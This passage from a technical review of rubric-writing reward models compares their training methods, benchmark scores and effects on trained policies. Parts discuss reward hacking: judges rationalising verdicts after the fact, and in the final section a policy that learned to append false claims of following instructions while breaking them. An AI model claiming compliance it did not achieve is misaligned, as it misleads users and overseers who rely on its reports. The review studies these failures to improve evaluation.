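Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, so the total is zero if the verdict is wrong and otherwise equals the reward for the reasons. They score the reasons by average precision, which is higher when the model lists the important ones first. If the annotators gave four reasons and the model's first and third match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. If its second and third match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.29.

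With this reward, the 30-billion-parameter model's rationale consistency rose to 0.3718 on HelpSteer3, and one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. On creative writing, consistency reached only 0.2526, barely above the untrained model's. Average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 84.6%, versus 80.3% for the verdict-only version. The method needs a human explanation for every training pair, which few datasets have.

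R-Align gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and a second model accepts the reasons given for it. Lai and colleagues used the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the second model because Gemini was too expensive to run throughout training. Gemini still wrote the reference explanations.

STEP-GRM supervises the parts of the evaluation separately. The model writes each criterion as a hard rule or a principle and immediately marks it as favoring A, favoring B or neutral. It is prompted not to make every criterion favor the eventual winner. Training adds two kinds of supervision that the finished model doesn't need.

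The first is a probe, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that reads the prompt, both answers and a single criterion, and decides which answer that criterion favours. It never sees the rest of the rubric, the reward model's marks or its final choice, so it can't copy them. Chen and colleagues freeze the probe before reinforcement learning begins, which keeps it from adapting to the model it checks. For a rubric with *m* criteria, the criterion reward is the share of marks on which the two models agree:

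$$R_{\text{crit}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[\ell_i=\ell_i^{\,p}]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the reward model's mark and $\ell_i^{\,p}$ is the probe's. The total is

$$R=1.0\,R_{\text{out}}+1.0\,R_{\text{crit}}+0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where the other terms reward a correct verdict and a valid format. If the probe agrees with the careful evaluation of the coastal walk, that evaluation earns 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the echo earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. GRPO learns from differences within a group of outputs, so the model now has a reason to prefer the careful version, even in a group where every verdict is right. But four careful marks followed by the wrong verdict earn only 1.2, so an echo that guesses the winner still does better than honest work that ends in a mistake.

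The other addition is self-distillation from a reference rubric. The reward model first writes its evaluation without the reference. The same model then rereads that text with the reference in its prompt, and software compares the probability of each token in the two situations:

$$\Delta_t=\log\pi(z_t\mid\text{with reference})-\log\pi(z_t\mid\text{without}),\qquad g_t=\sigma(5\Delta_t)$$

Training encourages each token in proportion to *g*, which is about 0.93 if the reference raises the token's probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and about 0.07 if it lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3. This term therefore trains the model mostly on the parts of its own text that the reference supports, and is weighted at a tenth of the main objective.

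On HelpSteer3, each addition mainly improved the part of the evaluation it was designed for:

| Training | Preference accuracy | Agreement with human criteria | Criterion-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| + verdict-only reward | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| + reference rubric, no probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| + probe, no reference rubric | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
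| + both (STEP-GRM) | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Criterion-level accuracy is 9.3 points lower without the probe, and agreement with human criteria is 6.5 points lower without the reference rubric, which puts it below the level the model had reached by imitation. This pattern is better evidence than the total gain, since any extra training might have improved everything a little.

Accuracy gains on standard benchmarks are small. With 4 billion parameters, STEP-GRM averages 79.7 on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.3 for verdict-only training, 78.6 without the probe and 78.9 without the reference rubric. An untrained 4-billion-parameter probe gave 78.5, no better than having no probe, and an untrained 32-billion-parameter probe gave 78.9. Doubling the size of the trained probe made no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that training the probe for the task matters more than its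 size, but the evidence is weak because the gaps are about a point and come from single training runs.

The probe learned from evaluations by a large teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which marked all the criteria and chose a winner in the same text. If the teacher tended to mark its chosen winner as better on every criterion, the probe would have learned to do the same. The probe isn't given the reward model's choice, but it is given both answers, so it could still pick a winner and mark the criteria to match. Rewarding agreement with such a probe would then reward the reward model for marking criteria to match its verdict. The reward model could also raise its score by writing easy criteria, such as "is written in English", which both models will mark neutral. The reference rubric should discourage that, but the version in the training prompt also shows which answer each criterion favours,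 so some of what the model learns from it may be which answer won.

### Does the final choice follow from the criteria?

STEP-GRM is prompted to decide by hard rules and use principles to break ties. But it also generates its final choice as text, and Chen and colleagues report no test of whether that choice agrees with the marks above it.

A model's verdict can contradict the reasons it writes. When Wang and colleagues rewarded their model only for its reasons, it learned to write reasons like the annotators' without using them to reach its verdicts, which became inconsistent with its reasoning.

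In the RM-R1 paper, Chen and colleagues claim that their model learns to "faithfully follow its own criteria". Their evidence is the sickle-cell case study, in which RM-R1 judged the winning answer better on all four criteria. A model that followed its criteria would write this if the answer really was better on all of them, but so would a model that picked the winner first and justified it afterwards. In the same example, the cold-start model picked the other answer and also judged its choice better on every criterion.

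Lai and colleagues tested RM-R1 on HelpSteer3. For the 32-billion-parameter version that writes rubrics, 32.9% of correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the decisive difference. That is a high rate for a model described as faithful, but it is lower than the 50.7% for the RM-R1 version without a rubric prompt and the 59.0% for RRM-32B. Writing a rubric may help a model state the right reasons, but this comparison can't show whether it does, because the models also differ in their starting points and training data. A missed reason also doesn't prove that RM-R1 ignored its rubric, since it may have faithfully applied a poor one.

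*Judging the Justification* offers a direct check on the last step. Its method, DeCert, scores an evaluation on whether its claims are valid, whether it covers the important differences, and whether its verdict follows. For the last of these, let *d_k* run from −1 (B is better on criterion *k*) to 1 (A is better), let *ω_k* be the criterion's weight, and let *v* be 1 for a verdict of A and −1 for B. The score is

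$$S=\frac12\Big(1+\min_{d}\;v\sum_k\omega_k d_k\Big)$$

The minimum is taken over every value of *d* that the written evaluation leaves open, so skipped criteria count against the verdict. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose the verdict is A, but the evaluation establishes only that A is more correct and B is clearer. In the worst case, B is also better on the two skipped criteria, so the sum is 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.30 − 0.25 = −0.40 and *S* is 0.30. If the evaluation also establishes that both answers follow the instructions equally well and A is more complete, the sum becomes 0.40 and *S* rises to 0.70.

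Sun and colleagues sample eight evaluations of each pair. When all eight reach the right verdict, the researchers train the model to prefer the best-argued evaluation to the worst-argued one. With the full method, the rate of conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Adding the all-correct examples raised the share of RM-Bench pairs that the model judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. But the researchers fixed the weights for each subject in advance, so the check can't show whether a model applies weights it wrote itself.

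The surest way to make the verdict follow from the criteria is to compute it outside the model. In ReVeR, code calculates the score from the criterion-level results, so *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* needs no separate test of this step. An overseer who deletes a criterion can recalculate the result exactly. A good overall impression of an answer could still bias the judge's marks, but the judge sees only one answer at a time, so it can't favour a winner it has already picked.

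### Experiments that change the rubric

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge would change its pass/fail mark when they reversed the meaning of a criterion but kept the answer the same. They used criteria written by clinicians for HealthBench and a small prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The mark changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers by a Llama model.

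The same judge seems to have trouble with the task in general, rather than just ignoring its rubric. It did little better when the researchers kept the criterion and reversed the answer, changing its mark in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the unchanged marks may also have been right. If a criterion changes from "advises stopping the drug" to "advises continuing the drug", an answer that mentions neither fails both. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria and answers, and the researchers checked their quality by hand.

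*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) found that the rubric strongly affected the verdicts of a reward model that reasons in compressed internal vectors instead of words. Across 398 pairs, editing a criterion to favour one answer raised the log-odds of choosing it by 4.58 on average, enough to take an undecided model from a 50% to a 99% chance of choosing that answer. Some of the shift was present before the model did any reasoning. The researchers also restored the original rubric in the prompt and replayed the reasoning produced under the edited one. The preference still moved, so the reasoning itself carried information about the criteria.

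C2 found similar results with text, where good and bad rubrics for the same pairs changed accuracy by 25 points. Both experiments gave the judge rubrics from outside that had been selected or edited to favour one side. They show that a rubric can steer a verdict, but an ordinary self-written rubric may have much less effect. Most of the ordinary self-written rubrics in C2 barely changed the judge's confidence.

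Other researchers test a judge's explanations by changing something irrelevant in the text it judges. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, padded one of two summaries with redundant text and compared three prompts on five small judge models. With a plain prompt, the probability of choosing the padded summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt named four criteria, it rose by 9 to 14 points. When the judges had to write notes with quotations for each criterion and then score from those notes alone, it rose by at most 2 points.

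Naming criteria therefore didn't protect the judges from a preference for length, and may have helped them justify it. But that prompt's output format puts the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may have chosen before writing anything about the criteria. Reward models that write a rubric first are closer to the version with notes. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the difference between the first two prompts is uncertain.

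The DeCert paper changed an important point in one answer from each of about 1,000 pairs. A Llama model's explanations took account of the change 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% afterwards. The explanations therefore depended on the answers rather than repeating a stock justification, but Sun and colleagues note that this doesn't establish that they reflect how the model decides.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes tests of whether a judge's mark on one criterion depends on the rest of the rubric. The judge marks a criterion alone and then within a longer rubric, or marks it before and after the criteria are reordered or unrelated ones are added. If the mark changes, something other than that criterion influenced it.

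None of these experiments reuses a trained reward model's own rubrics in new evaluations, though this would be fairly simple. Researchers could find pairs on which the model sometimes picks A and sometimes B, take the rubric from an output that chose A, and have the model rewrite everything after it. If the model then chose A 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time with a rubric from an output that chose B, the rubric would strongly influence the verdict. If both rates were near 50%, the model would be deciding later in the text.

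Even a strong result would not rule out one form of rationalisation in RM-R1, STEP-GRM and other models that read the answers before writing a rubric. Such a model could lean towards answer A, write a rubric that suits A, and then follow the rubric faithfully. A model that writes its rubric from the prompt alone can't tailor it to either answer.

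## How do small trained reward models compare with larger judge models?

The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored higher on average than GPT-4o and a 340-billion-parameter scalar reward model. But both date from 2024, and a 27-billion-parameter general-purpose model from 2026 beats RM-R1 without any training as a judge. Small reward models still do better than larger ones at some kinds of judging, especially when they can run programs or judge the same answer several times.

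### RM-R1 against the models of 2024

Chen and colleagues tested RM-R1 on three benchmarks. These are the main results:

| Model | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, DeepSeek family | 32 billion | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| RM-R1, Qwen family | 32 billion | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM, scalar | 70 billion | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
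| GPT-4o, prompted | undisclosed | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| Skywork-Reward, scalar | 8 billion | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| Nemotron-4, scalar | 340 billion | 92.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | undisclosed | 84.2 | 61.0 | 70.6 | 71.9 |

Chen and colleagues' headline claim is that RM-R1 beats larger models "by up to 4.9%". They don't explain the figure, but it matches the relative gain over GPT-4o (81.5 / 77.7 ≈ 1.049), which is a lead of 3.8 percentage points. "Up to" is also misleading, because the lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 9.6 points.

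Almost all of the best RM-R1 model's lead over GPT-4o comes from RM-Bench, where it is 11.4 points ahead. It is 4.2 points ahead on RewardBench but 4.0 behind on RMB, so both models average about 80.3 across those two benchmarks. INF-ORM averages 82.8 on the same two.

RM-R1's gains on RM-Bench come from maths and code, where it scores 91.8 and 74.1, compared with 73.9 and 63.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the earlier models. In chat, it scores 74.2, which is lower than the 78.6 scored by SOLAR, an older model with 10.7 billion parameters. In safety, it scores 95.4, while the small Skywork model scores 95.7.

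INF-ORM's results in maths and code depend heavily on the benchmark. It scores 99.1 on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which are mostly maths and code, but only 65.6 in maths and 56.8 in code on RM-Bench. RM-Bench varies the style of the answers, and at its hardest level the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one. INF-ORM's accuracy falls from 91.8% at the easiest level to 44.8% at the hardest, while RM-R1's falls only from 89.5% to 76.7%. INF-ORM therefore seems to rely on style cues that happen to favour the right answer in RewardBench.

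RM-R1 was also trained heavily on the kinds of tasks it judges best. About two-thirds of its 72,000 training pairs are reasoning problems, and the top model was built on a reasoning model already strong in maths. GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers, so a prompted reasoning model would have been a more informative comparison. When Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 300 RewardBench items, it scored 95.6 on reasoning but only 73.7 on Chat Hard and 73.3 on safety. Long reasoning alone may therefore explain much of RM-R1's success in maths, while its scores on Chat Hard (80.3) and safety (91.1) probably owe more to training as a judge.

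The GPT-4o average combines RewardBench and RM-Bench scores from the August 2024 version with an RMB score from the May version.

### Thirty-two judgments from one small model

A small model can make up for its size by judging the same answers repeatedly. Liu and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM evaluate each set of answers up to 32 times, shuffling the answers each time, and added up the scores. In a second version, the meta RM rated the evaluations and the system kept only the higher-rated half. The average below covers RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE.

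| Evaluations per item | RewardBench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1, most probable text | 86.0 | 69.9 |
| 1, random sample | 85.2 | 67.9 |
| 8, all counted | 87.7 | 70.6 |
| 8, filtered by the meta RM | 89.8 | 72.0 |
| 32, all counted | 88.5 | 71.0 |
| 32, filtered by the meta RM | 90.4 | 72.8 |

With 32 evaluations filtered by the meta RM, the model scores higher than GPT-4o, which averages 71.3 from a single evaluation. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 4.9 points over one randomly sampled evaluation from the same model. But a user who wanted only one evaluation would take the most probable text, and the gain over that is 2.9 points, or 1.1 without the meta RM.

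Liu and colleagues also trained larger versions of DeepSeek-GRM and tested them on RewardBench with one evaluation each. The 236-billion-parameter version scored 85.3 and the 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4. The 27-billion-parameter model matched the largest version when it used 32 votes, and beat it when it used eight filtered votes. They conclude that using more computation during evaluation can help more than using a larger model.

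The larger versions had much less training, however. They skipped reinforcement learning for lack of resources and learned from only 50,000 filtered evaluations, while the small model learned from 186,000 and then had reinforcement learning on up to 237,000 further examples. Before reinforcement learning, the small model scored 84.5 with one evaluation and 85.3 with eight, about three points below the largest version. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can match a larger one that had much less training.

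The small model also doesn't necessarily save computation. The 671-billion-parameter model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas the small one uses all 27 billion. For evaluations of the same length, eight from the small model require nearly six times as much computation as one from the large model, and 32 require about 23 times as much. The small model's advantages are that it needs far less memory and can write its evaluations in parallel, so eight take little longer than one.

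In an ablation by Liu and colleagues, removing self-written principles lowered the average from 69.9 to 67.5, so the principles do seem to help. But eight votes added 0.5 points without principles and 0.7 points with them, which gives little support to their suggestion that voting works because each evaluation brings different principles. Averaging out random errors could explain most of the benefit in both cases. On RubricBench, sampling more rubrics didn't help.

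The meta RM probably picks out good answers as well as good evaluations. When the system kept only the evaluation that the meta RM rated highest out of 32, accuracy rose from 60.4 to 65.2 on PPE's correctness questions but fell from 69.7 to 65.2 on RMB. Both scores moved closer to those of a scalar model that the team trained for comparison (66.7 on PPE correctness and 57.9 on RMB), and the meta RM is itself a scalar model.

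Repeated judgments can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. On PPE's correctness questions, 32 votes raised accuracy from 59.8 to 60.4, and filtering them raised it to 63.2. Giving the model the true answers raised accuracy to 91.6.

### A 4-billion-parameter system against its teacher

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* compares ReVeR, which uses two 4-billion-parameter models, with other reward models on eleven sets of preference pairs. The table shows ReVeR after reinforcement learning, the better-scoring RM-R1 model, and ReVeR's teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. IFEval and IFBench consist of instructions that software can check, such as word limits.

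| Test | ReVeR, one judgment | ReVeR, five judgments | RM-R1, 32 billion | Teacher, one judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 85.4 | 90.5 | 95.3 | 82.5 |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 74.3 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 81.5 |
| IFEval pairs | 83.3 | 88.4 | 63.2 | 82.2 |
| IFBench pairs | 75.9 | 80.2 | 58.6 | 73.4 |
| RM-Bench: chat | 65.4 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 69.2 |
| RewardBench 2: precise instructions | 55.0 | 59.4 | 36.9 | 53.1 |
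| RewardBench 2: staying on topic | 69.6 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 74.7 |
| RubricBench: chat | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.6 | 53.9 |
| RubricBench: instructions | 62.1 | 65.0 | 48.0 | 66.7 |
| JudgeBench: knowledge | 64.4 | 69.2 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| JudgeBench: reasoning | 72.9 | 83.9 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| **Average** | **69.1** | **73.8** | **65.6** | **71.7** |

With one judgment per answer, ReVeR averages 3.5 points higher than RM-R1 across eleven tests, though RM-R1 scores higher on six of them. ReVeR's average is higher because of the four tests that concern exact instructions, where it leads by an average of 17 points. RM-R1 leads by an average of about four points on the other seven. The table also leaves out maths and code, RM-R1's best subjects.

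ReVeR's ability to run programs explains part of its lead on exact instructions. Using the same judging procedure, its untrained starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 70.7 on IFEval pairs and 61.9 on IFBench pairs, ahead of RM-R1 on both. Qwen3.5-4B is also newer than the models RM-R1 was built on. Training added another 12 to 14 points on each test. The training data included 1,570 pairs with IFEval-style instructions, but no prompts from either test.

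Judging each answer five times raises ReVeR's average by 4.7 points, which puts it above its teacher. The gain is largest on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs, where accuracy rises by 11 points. But the teacher judged each answer only once, and five judgments would probably have improved its results too.

### What newer models can do without training

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) compared trained reward models with newer general-purpose models. The paper's own system is a prompted judge with access to a folder of instructions, checklists, grading criteria and checking programs. It opens only the files it needs for each question.

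| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | prompted, with files | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | trained, scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | prompted | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| RRM-32B | trained, generative | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | prompted | 79.0 | 82.2 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
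| RM-R1, 32 billion | trained, generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted | 64.7 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 65.9 |

Qwen3.5-27B is slightly smaller than RM-R1 and has no special training as a judge, but it scores 13.5 points higher on average. RM-R1 still beats the two proprietary models from 2024, so its original result holds up, but general-purpose models have since overtaken it.

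Larger models do not consistently score higher in this table. Qwen3.5-27B beats the related 122-billion-parameter model by nearly eight points, perhaps because the larger model uses only 10 billion parameters for each token. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model, which writes no reasons, beats both.

The scalar model's advantage disappears on IF-RewardBench, where judges rank several answers by how well they follow instructions and are scored by rank correlation with the correct order. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513, GPT-5-mini 0.456 and Qwen3.5-27B 0.411, while Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 0.133 and RM-R1 0.052. Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same generation as RM-R1's starting model but was not trained as a reward model, scored 0.048. On this task, the generation of the underlying model seems to matter far more than training as a reward model. Skill-RM scored 0.524 with its folder of files, so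 a better procedure let a 27-billion-parameter open model match Gemini 3 Flash.

The strongest proprietary models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench or JudgeBench. Two November 2026 papers on new reward models, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* and *RightDiff*, still used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their proprietary judges. A small model that beats those two judges may be far behind the ones developers could use today.

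*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) offers the closest substitute for a direct comparison. It tests recent judges on answers to problems from MATH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval and MBPP+. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was right 90.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 87.7% of the time with extended thinking and 78.1% without it. DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8 on PPE's correctness questions, which come from the same five sources. The items and scoring may differ, so these results aren't strictly comparable, but the 31-point gap between Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-GRM is too large to dismiss. Opus 5.5 did about as well without reference answers as DeepSeek-GRM did with them.

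### What makes these comparisons unfair

Many comparisons give the larger judge a single plain prompt, while the small model uses a prompt it was trained to follow. The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), switching from the basic prompt to a long one lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3% but raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 94.8% to 98.0%. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues pasted Skill-RM's resources straight into the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's average fell from 83.9 to 81.0.

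The scoring scale can have an even larger effect. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Opus 5.5 fell from 90.7% to 67.3% when it scored answers from 1 to 6 instead of 1 to 100, because the shorter scale produced more ties. Papers also handle ties differently. Liu and colleagues break them at random, so a tie counts as correct half the time on average, while ReVeR's evaluation counts every tie as an error. A model that tied on 20% of pairs would score ten percentage points higher with random tie-breaking.

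The order of the answers causes a similar problem for pairwise judges. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a generative judge changed its verdict on 21.9% of items when the answers were swapped, compared with 0.2% for a reward model that scored each answer separately. A benchmark that requires the same verdict in both orders therefore penalises pairwise judges much more than a benchmark that shows each pair once. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, RM-Bench scores from pairwise judges aren't directly comparable with those from scalar models, though RM-R1's results list them side by side.

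Small reward models often train on data that resembles the test data. ReVeR, for example, trained on data from HelpSteer3, one of RubricBench's sources. Training a model on the preferences of a particular group of annotators is legitimate if it will serve similar users, but a prompted judge has not been trained on those preferences.

Contamination is worse, because a model that has seen the test items can have memorized them. Chen and colleagues marked three Skywork models in their RewardBench results as possibly contaminated, including the 8-billion-parameter scalar model in the first table. They didn't mark RM-R1, which was trained on a cleaned subset of a later version of the Skywork data. Outsiders can't check the proprietary models in the same way. RewardBench has been public since 2024, so newer models may well have been trained on its questions.

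JudgeBench is biased in the other direction, because GPT-4o wrote the answers in its main set and models seem to do relatively worse at judging their own answers.

Baseline scores also differ between papers, sometimes by more than the improvement a paper reports:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 61.0 on RM-Bench in the RM-R1 paper and 74.5 in the Skill-RM paper. The higher score would raise its average in the first table from 71.9 to 76.4.
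- The 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model of the Qwen family scores 93.6 on RewardBench's chat pairs in its own paper and 73.5 in the ReVeR paper. The higher score would add 1.8 points to its eleven-test average.
- RM-R1's JudgeBench score of 56.1 in the Skill-RM paper is hard to reconcile with the 66.6 on knowledge and 75.8 on reasoning in the ReVeR paper. If the scoring rules were the same, the model would have to be right on only about a fifth of the maths and code pairs, which is implausible for a maths specialist.

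The last difference doesn't change the ranking much. If RM-R1's JudgeBench score were 70, its average in the Skill-RM comparison would be 75.0, still almost nine points below the prompted Qwen3.5-27B. The gaps between ReVeR, Rubric-ARM and RM-R1 are only a few points, so errors of this kind could change their order.

### Can a student exceed its teacher?

DeepSeek-GRM outscores DeepSeek-V2.5, the 236-billion-parameter model that wrote its training evaluations, on all four tests. It scores 86.0 to DeepSeek-V2.5's 81.5 on RewardBench and 69.0 to 65.7 on RMB, and it leads by one to two points on both parts of PPE. It was already ahead on all four when it had only been trained to imitate DeepSeek-V2.5's evaluations.

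A student can outperform its teacher because it also learns from the preference labels, which were used to filter out the teacher's wrong verdicts and then to set the reward in reinforcement learning. The student's advantage should therefore be largest where the labels contain information the teacher lacks, such as what particular annotators prefer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the labelled verdict on about 75% of the pairs used for RM-R1's distillation. During reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model's average reward rose to about 0.7, which corresponds to 85% correct verdicts. Training seems to have used each pair only once, so the model hadn't already been trained on the pairs it was judging. If those pairs were about as hard as the distillation pairs, RM-R1 had become better than its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at predicting these labels. The paper gives no benchmark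 scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3, so it's unclear whether the advantage carries over to other data.

When each model judges once, ReVeR's student model beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash by one to three points on ordinary chat and on three of the four tests of exact instructions. It trails by 4.8 points on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, 7.2 on Chat Hard and 9.0 on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs. Training can teach a small model to split an instruction into rules and check them with a program, but it doesn't seem to give the model its teacher's knowledge or reasoning ability.

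A small reward model can also help a larger judge. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.1% on Chat Hard, a gain of only about nine of 456 items, and from 56.0% to 58.3% on PPE's instruction-following test when Liu and colleagues gave it principles written by DeepSeek-GRM. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. After the researchers filtered them using the correct labels, they still worked slightly worse than DeepSeek-GRM's.

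## Do these reward models train better policies?

These reward models usually train better policies, by a few points. But the reward model with the higher preference accuracy doesn't always produce the better policy. One policy learned to generate claims that it had followed its instructions while following them less often than before.

### Three ways to use a score

Best-of-N selection, which returns the highest-scoring of several answers, leaves the policy itself unchanged.

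Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers. It makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the policy. The reward model selects the pairs before training starts.

In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's answers during training. This is the most demanding use of a reward model, because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score. A flaw in the reward model that affects a few answers early in training can affect many more later.

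A pairwise judge suits DPO, which requires only a winner and a loser, but GRPO requires a score for every answer. Rubric-ARM scores each answer by comparing it, in both orders, with the policy's own most probable answer, so the only possible scores are 0, ½ and 1. If all six answers in a group win both comparisons, they all score 1 and provide no training signal for GRPO, whereas a pointwise judge could still rank them.

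### Choosing the best of sixteen

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* tests ReVeR with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, as the policy. The policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt in IFEval and MulDimIF, two benchmarks whose instructions software can check. Each reward model then picked one answer per prompt.

| Selection | IFEval | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 75.3 | 49.2 |
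| Best rival reward model, 16 answers | 81.4 | 55.2 |
| ReVeR, 16 answers | 85.1 | 60.3 |
| Perfect selection, 16 answers | 89.9 | 69.5 |

ReVeR achieved 67% of the possible gain on IFEval and 55% on MulDimIF. It did better choosing from four answers than every rival did choosing from sixteen.

These benchmarks suit ReVeR, whose judge can write programs much like the benchmarks' own checkers. A developer who already has such a checker doesn't need a reward model. ReVeR is more useful for ordinary requests that contain a word limit or a forbidden term but have no checker.

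### Training the policy

The same paper trained the policy with ReVeR and with two pairwise systems, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM, a related system trained only by imitation. For DPO, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt and ReVeR scored each one twice. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair if their scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.05. For GRPO, the policy wrote six answers per prompt, and each answer's ReVeR score was its reward. About three-quarters of the 21,627 prompts came from an instruction-following dataset.

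Arena-Hard is the only chat benchmark in the table. A judge model compares the tested model's answers to difficult requests with another model's answers. The style-controlled version adjusts for length and formatting.

| Training | Reward model | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Style-controlled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 77.0 | 33.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
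| DPO | Rubric-RM | 78.9 | 35.0 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| DPO | Rubric-ARM | 80.3 | 34.0 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 55.5 |
| DPO | ReVeR, distilled | 81.7 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| DPO | ReVeR, after RL | 82.3 | 36.4 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| GRPO | Rubric-RM | 80.0 | 34.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |
| GRPO | Rubric-ARM | 73.8 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 | 51.8 |
| GRPO | ReVeR, distilled | 81.1 | 34.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
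| GRPO | ReVeR, after RL | 80.9 | 37.8 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 57.4 |

ReVeR's best policy scores an average of 57.9 with DPO and 57.4 with GRPO, up from 53.9 before training. Most of the gain comes from instruction following. No ReVeR policy gains more than 1.7 points on Arena-Hard with style control.

Reinforcement learning raised ReVeR's preference accuracy by a point. The policy trained with the updated reward model was half a point worse under DPO and 0.8 points better under GRPO, but these differences mean little with only one training run each. The gap between the two pairwise systems is harder to dismiss. Rubric-ARM is 2.4 points more accurate than Rubric-RM on the paper's preference tests, but its policy averages 3.3 points lower under GRPO.

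### The policy that vouched for itself

On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with Rubric-ARM and GRPO looks like the best of the group, with a gain of 9.1 points. Style control cuts the gain to 2.5 points, and on IFEval and MulDimIF the policy does worse than before training. Its answers show what happened:

| Behaviour | Before training | Rubric-ARM | Rubric-RM | ReVeR, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
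| IFEval answers ending in a summary or self-assessment (of 541) | 10 | 133 | 17 | 23 |
| Of these, answers that claim compliance | 1 | 56 | 1 | 2 |
| IFEval answers opening with bold text or a heading | 17 | 117 | 58 | 43 |
| MulDimIF answers that claim compliance (of 1,200) | 14 | 228 | 47 | 25 |
| Capitalisation requirements broken | 4% | 63% | 34% | 4% |

A response can break a rule by claiming to follow it. If a user asks for a reply entirely in lower case, an answer that obeys and then adds "All text is in lowercase" fails because of the capital A.

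IFEval's lenient marking also tests each answer without its first line, its last line and its bold or italic formatting. Under this marking, the policy followed every instruction on 75.4% of prompts, up from 63.4% and slightly above the untrained policy's 74.5%. Much of the damage therefore comes from what the policy added around its answers.

A judge that only reads is bad at counting, so when an answer ends with the claim that it has exactly 120 words, the judge can more easily rely on the claim than check it. If such answers win even slightly more comparisons, GRPO makes them more common. ReVeR's judge can count the words with a program, and the claim can affect that count only by adding words to it.

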